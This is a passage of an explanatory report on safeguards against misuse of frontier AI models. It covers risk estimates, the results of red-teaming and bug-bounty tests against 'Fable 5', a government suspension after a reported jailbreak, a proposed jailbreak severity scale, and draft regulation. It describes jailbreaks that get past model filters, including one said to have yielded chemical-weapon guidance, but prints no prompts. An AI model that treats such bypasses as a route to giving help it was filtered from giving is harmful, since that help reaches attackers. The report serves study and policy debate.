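But closed models keep advancing, so they can usually do some tasks that open models can't. Filters on those tasks keep each new ability away from most attackers until an open model catches up. Attackers evidently value the extra ability. In the autumn of 2026, some criminals bought illegal access to commercial models even though cheap open ones were available, and the operator of the chikungunya platform returned to Claude after the bans despite having more permissive models.

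How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders repair flaws during it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders have access to the model from the start. The table compares defenders who repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month with those who repair 2%.

| Months until attackers get a similar model | Flaws left at 10% a month | Flaws left at 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
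| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 729 | 941 |
| 6 | 531 | 886 |
| 12 | 282 | 785 |

Six months of delay removes nearly half of the targets for the faster group of defenders but only about a ninth for the slower one. In the autumn, criminals mostly exploited weaknesses that organisations could have fixed earlier, so many real defenders are probably closer to the slower rate. This strengthens the case for wider verified access, because a head start for 200 organisations does little for those outside the programme. A filter that blocks defensive work also takes away some of the time it was meant to give defenders.

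In biology, a few months is too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine, but a delay still helps because it postpones the danger even if nobody prepares. thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that figure is $200 billion, and a freely available model would raise the annual chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the model would add $20 billion of expected damage a year. Keeping its abilities out of reach for six months would then avoid $10 billion.

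The risk still appears after those six months, and it persists. Reducing it permanently requires defences outside the model, such as having companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request. Gounder also finds gaps in that screening and in the US federal rules for risky research.

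## How anyone judges that the safeguards are enough

Filters, monitoring and vetting all fail sometimes, so a company that wants to release a dangerous model has to decide how much failure is tolerable, and in most cases it is judging its own safeguards.

### From a crossed threshold to a release

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company writes threat scenarios. One might describe a biology graduate with €20,000 and a rented garage who questions the model for three months through an ordinary account. Testers then act as that graduate and try to get past the safeguards.

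The company uses the results to estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It explains its reasoning in a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough to release in a particular way. Senior people then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process.

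The steps don't always run in that order. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also counts evaluation before release as a safeguard, because the results shape the other safeguards and the conditions of release. After a failed test, the company may retrain a filter and start again, or offer the model only to vetted users.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is an early published account of such a decision. It accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 and covers protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic began preparing these measures before any of its models required them, because it expected one soon might.

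The residual risk from one scenario is roughly

$$R = n \times q \times G$$

where $n$ is the number of people who seriously attempt it each year, $q$ is the share who get useful help despite the safeguards, and $G$ is the expected harm that this help adds per person. Suppose 50 people a year try to start an epidemic that would cost €1 trillion, and 2% of them get past the safeguards. If the model's help raises such a person's chance of success by 1 in 50,000, $G$ is €20 million, and so is $R$.

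Tests of the safeguards provide evidence only about $q$. Uplift trials provide some evidence about $G$, and $n$ is largely a guess. If each estimate could be up to three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from €0.7 million to €540 million a year.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's framework aims for an "acceptable level" of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counted twelve companies with such policies, also uses "acceptable level" to describe the policies' shared goal. Neither phrase settles whether €20 million a year is low enough, or whether the company should judge by the middle or the top of the range.

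"Minimize" alone would mean reducing the risk as much as possible, which a company could do by never releasing the model. "Sufficiently" allows the company to stop earlier, but the framework doesn't specify when. "Acceptable" doesn't specify who has to accept the risk, and most of the people an epidemic would kill have no say in the release.

A numerical limit would still require judgement. A company could meet it by assuming fewer attackers, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that assumption wrong. But the company would have to commit to a figure, which critics could at least dispute.

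### Testing the safeguards

Companies test their safeguards by paying outside specialists to attack them, offering rewards for reported failures, giving government institutes access, and running automated attacks. Anthropic did all four with Fable 5. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives the results for cybersecurity. A universal jailbreak, the most serious kind, unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow one unblocks something specific.

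| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns | 5.4% success, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited one Firefox flaw, against an earlier version of the safeguards |
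| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step work |

Automated attacks are easy to repeat, so they are useful for comparing models. The 5.4% figure overstates the danger because most of the tasks were simple. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of the version it was releasing.

Paid specialists bring more skill, but the company decides what they test. 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs both attacked Opus 4.8 while it was running with Fable 5's safeguards. Their work is stronger evidence about the filters than about Fable 5 itself, which has its own refusals and might do more damage than Opus 4.8 once a filter fails.

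A bounty attracts many people and pays only those who succeed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic alone decides what a report is worth. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, suspect that such agreements already put off some capable testers. If so, a bounty may produce no reports partly because those testers didn't take part.

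A little mathematics shows what hours without a success are worth. If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If testers found one jailbreak every 333 hours on average, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The public bounty therefore makes it unlikely that testers like these would average less than 333 hours per jailbreak. But 100 equally skilled attackers working full-time would put in 4,000 hours in a week and, at that rate, find about 12 jailbreaks.

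The formula also counts every tester's hour equally. The UK institute took only a few hours to develop its jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, although it never got the model through a complete attack. It warned that this time doesn't measure how robust Fable 5 is, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods. Still, the contrast with the bounty suggests that who does the testing matters at least as much as the number of hours.

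No amount of testing is likely to show that a model has no jailbreaks. Announcing the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the UK government said that safeguards were improving but that testers could still bypass every system the institute had examined. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The remaining risk depends on how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, which the proof does not estimate.

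Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it didn't expect to block every jailbreak. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks require a lot of resources to develop, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. A safety case built on this plan also needs evidence about detection, because failed attacks on the filters don't show whether monitoring would catch successful ones. Testing a filter also can't reveal a route that bypasses it, like the one Anthropic left open to its contractors for eleven months.

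### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details.

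At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring government approval before it could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

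Officials worried that anyone who got past Fable 5's filters would have the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's vetted users. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

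A person quoted by the news outlet Semafor said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws found with it as minor and already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and its later tests confirmed this. It also said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That is hard to dispute, since the UK institute has bypassed every system it tested.

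Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, said the researchers had asked what any defender might ask. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter to the government from nearly 80 security executives and experts. They wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

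Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing of much value to an attacker, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have gotten the model to do, which was the officials' main worry. Testers could have settled that question by trying the method on much harder tasks, but no independent body had published such a test when Lutnick sent his letter.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks going through the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained the classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Lutnick's department, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

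Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't. Whoever measured it, the figure covers one method, so it can't show how many others would work.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

No neutral body judged the jailbreak by a standard both sides had agreed beforehand. The evidence came from an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic assessed its own model, and the department that imposed the controls also housed the centre that tested the repair. The open letter's signatories asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called for independent testing instead of reliance on companies' blog posts.

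Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out how. Without one, the limits were unclear even to other companies. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration. Someone familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A finding gets points on four axes.

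| Axis | Few or no points | Many points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a big speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

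If $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ are the scores on the four axes, the total is

$$S = g + b + w + d \qquad \text{if } g > 0$$

and a table converts $S$ into a level. If $g$ is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding points makes sense on a logarithmic scale, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them:

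$$\log(xy) = \log x + \log y$$

If each point stood for a doubling, for example, a finding with three more points than another would be eight times as serious. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds zero harm, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Zero has no logarithm, so no number of points can represent it, and the scale needs a separate rule for that case.

Suppose a student posts a prompt that gets a model to find flaws in a hotel's booking software. The prompt finds dozens of flaws of different kinds, works on the first try, and has reached thousands of people, so it would score highly for breadth, ease and discoverability. But free scanners already detect every one of these flaws, so the capability gain is zero and the stopping rule makes the finding CJS-0. Without that rule, engineers might have rushed to fix a jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability.

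Suppose instead that the prompt reveals one critical flaw that no other tool can find, and the student reports it privately. The capability gain is above zero, but breadth and discoverability both score zero. The total could be modest even if 10,000 hotels use the software. Anthropic can then raise the level, and its draft gives a case much like this one as a reason to do so. It can also raise the level if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

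Nobody may use discretion to lower the calculated level. This is a sensible precaution if companies do the scoring, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast that their models withstand outside testing and so have a reason to play down a jailbreak. But it doesn't protect the axis scores. If a company gives a finding zero for capability gain, the assessment ends, whatever the other three scores would have been.

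Clear cases are easy to agree on, such as two of Anthropic's examples that Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding would also be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same. A sceptical official might reply that Anthropic wrote the scale that supports its own case. The stopping rule is still right, but it leaves open the harder question of who decides what existing tools can do, especially since what they can do changes over time, as it did for Log4Shell.

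Resilient Cyber compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped using that system to set repair deadlines, because the scores don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach it. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot. Resilient Cyber also wants an independent standards group to run the scale, since people would have less reason to trust a scale owned by the companies it rates.

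### Who may judge

Company staff know the model best, but their employer loses money if they decide against a release. Staff also control what happens to reports from outside the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

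Some of this silence may come from fear that a record of a reported danger could later help someone sue the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company at once and allow publication after a fix. Software has had a similar body since 1988. Anthropic has taken a partial step by opening a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The channel requires no confidentiality agreement but doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic's biology programme still requires an agreement.

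Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can see internal evidence that a bounty hunter can't. However, they need the company's consent to be there, and OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope.

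CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have no product to sell. They can test a model before its release, but neither has the authority to license it. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and quick warnings about significant jailbreaks. These promises are voluntary. The government's power in June came from export law, which Congress did not write to judge whether a filter works.

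Members of Congress have proposed regulators with a clearer role. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by December 4. None is law, but each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

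| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act would change the process most directly, because companies could no longer make the final decision to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let officials examine the evidence more closely, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Under any of the three, the regulator would have the same uncertain estimates of $n$, $q$ and $G$ that companies have now, and would still have to decide how much risk to accept.
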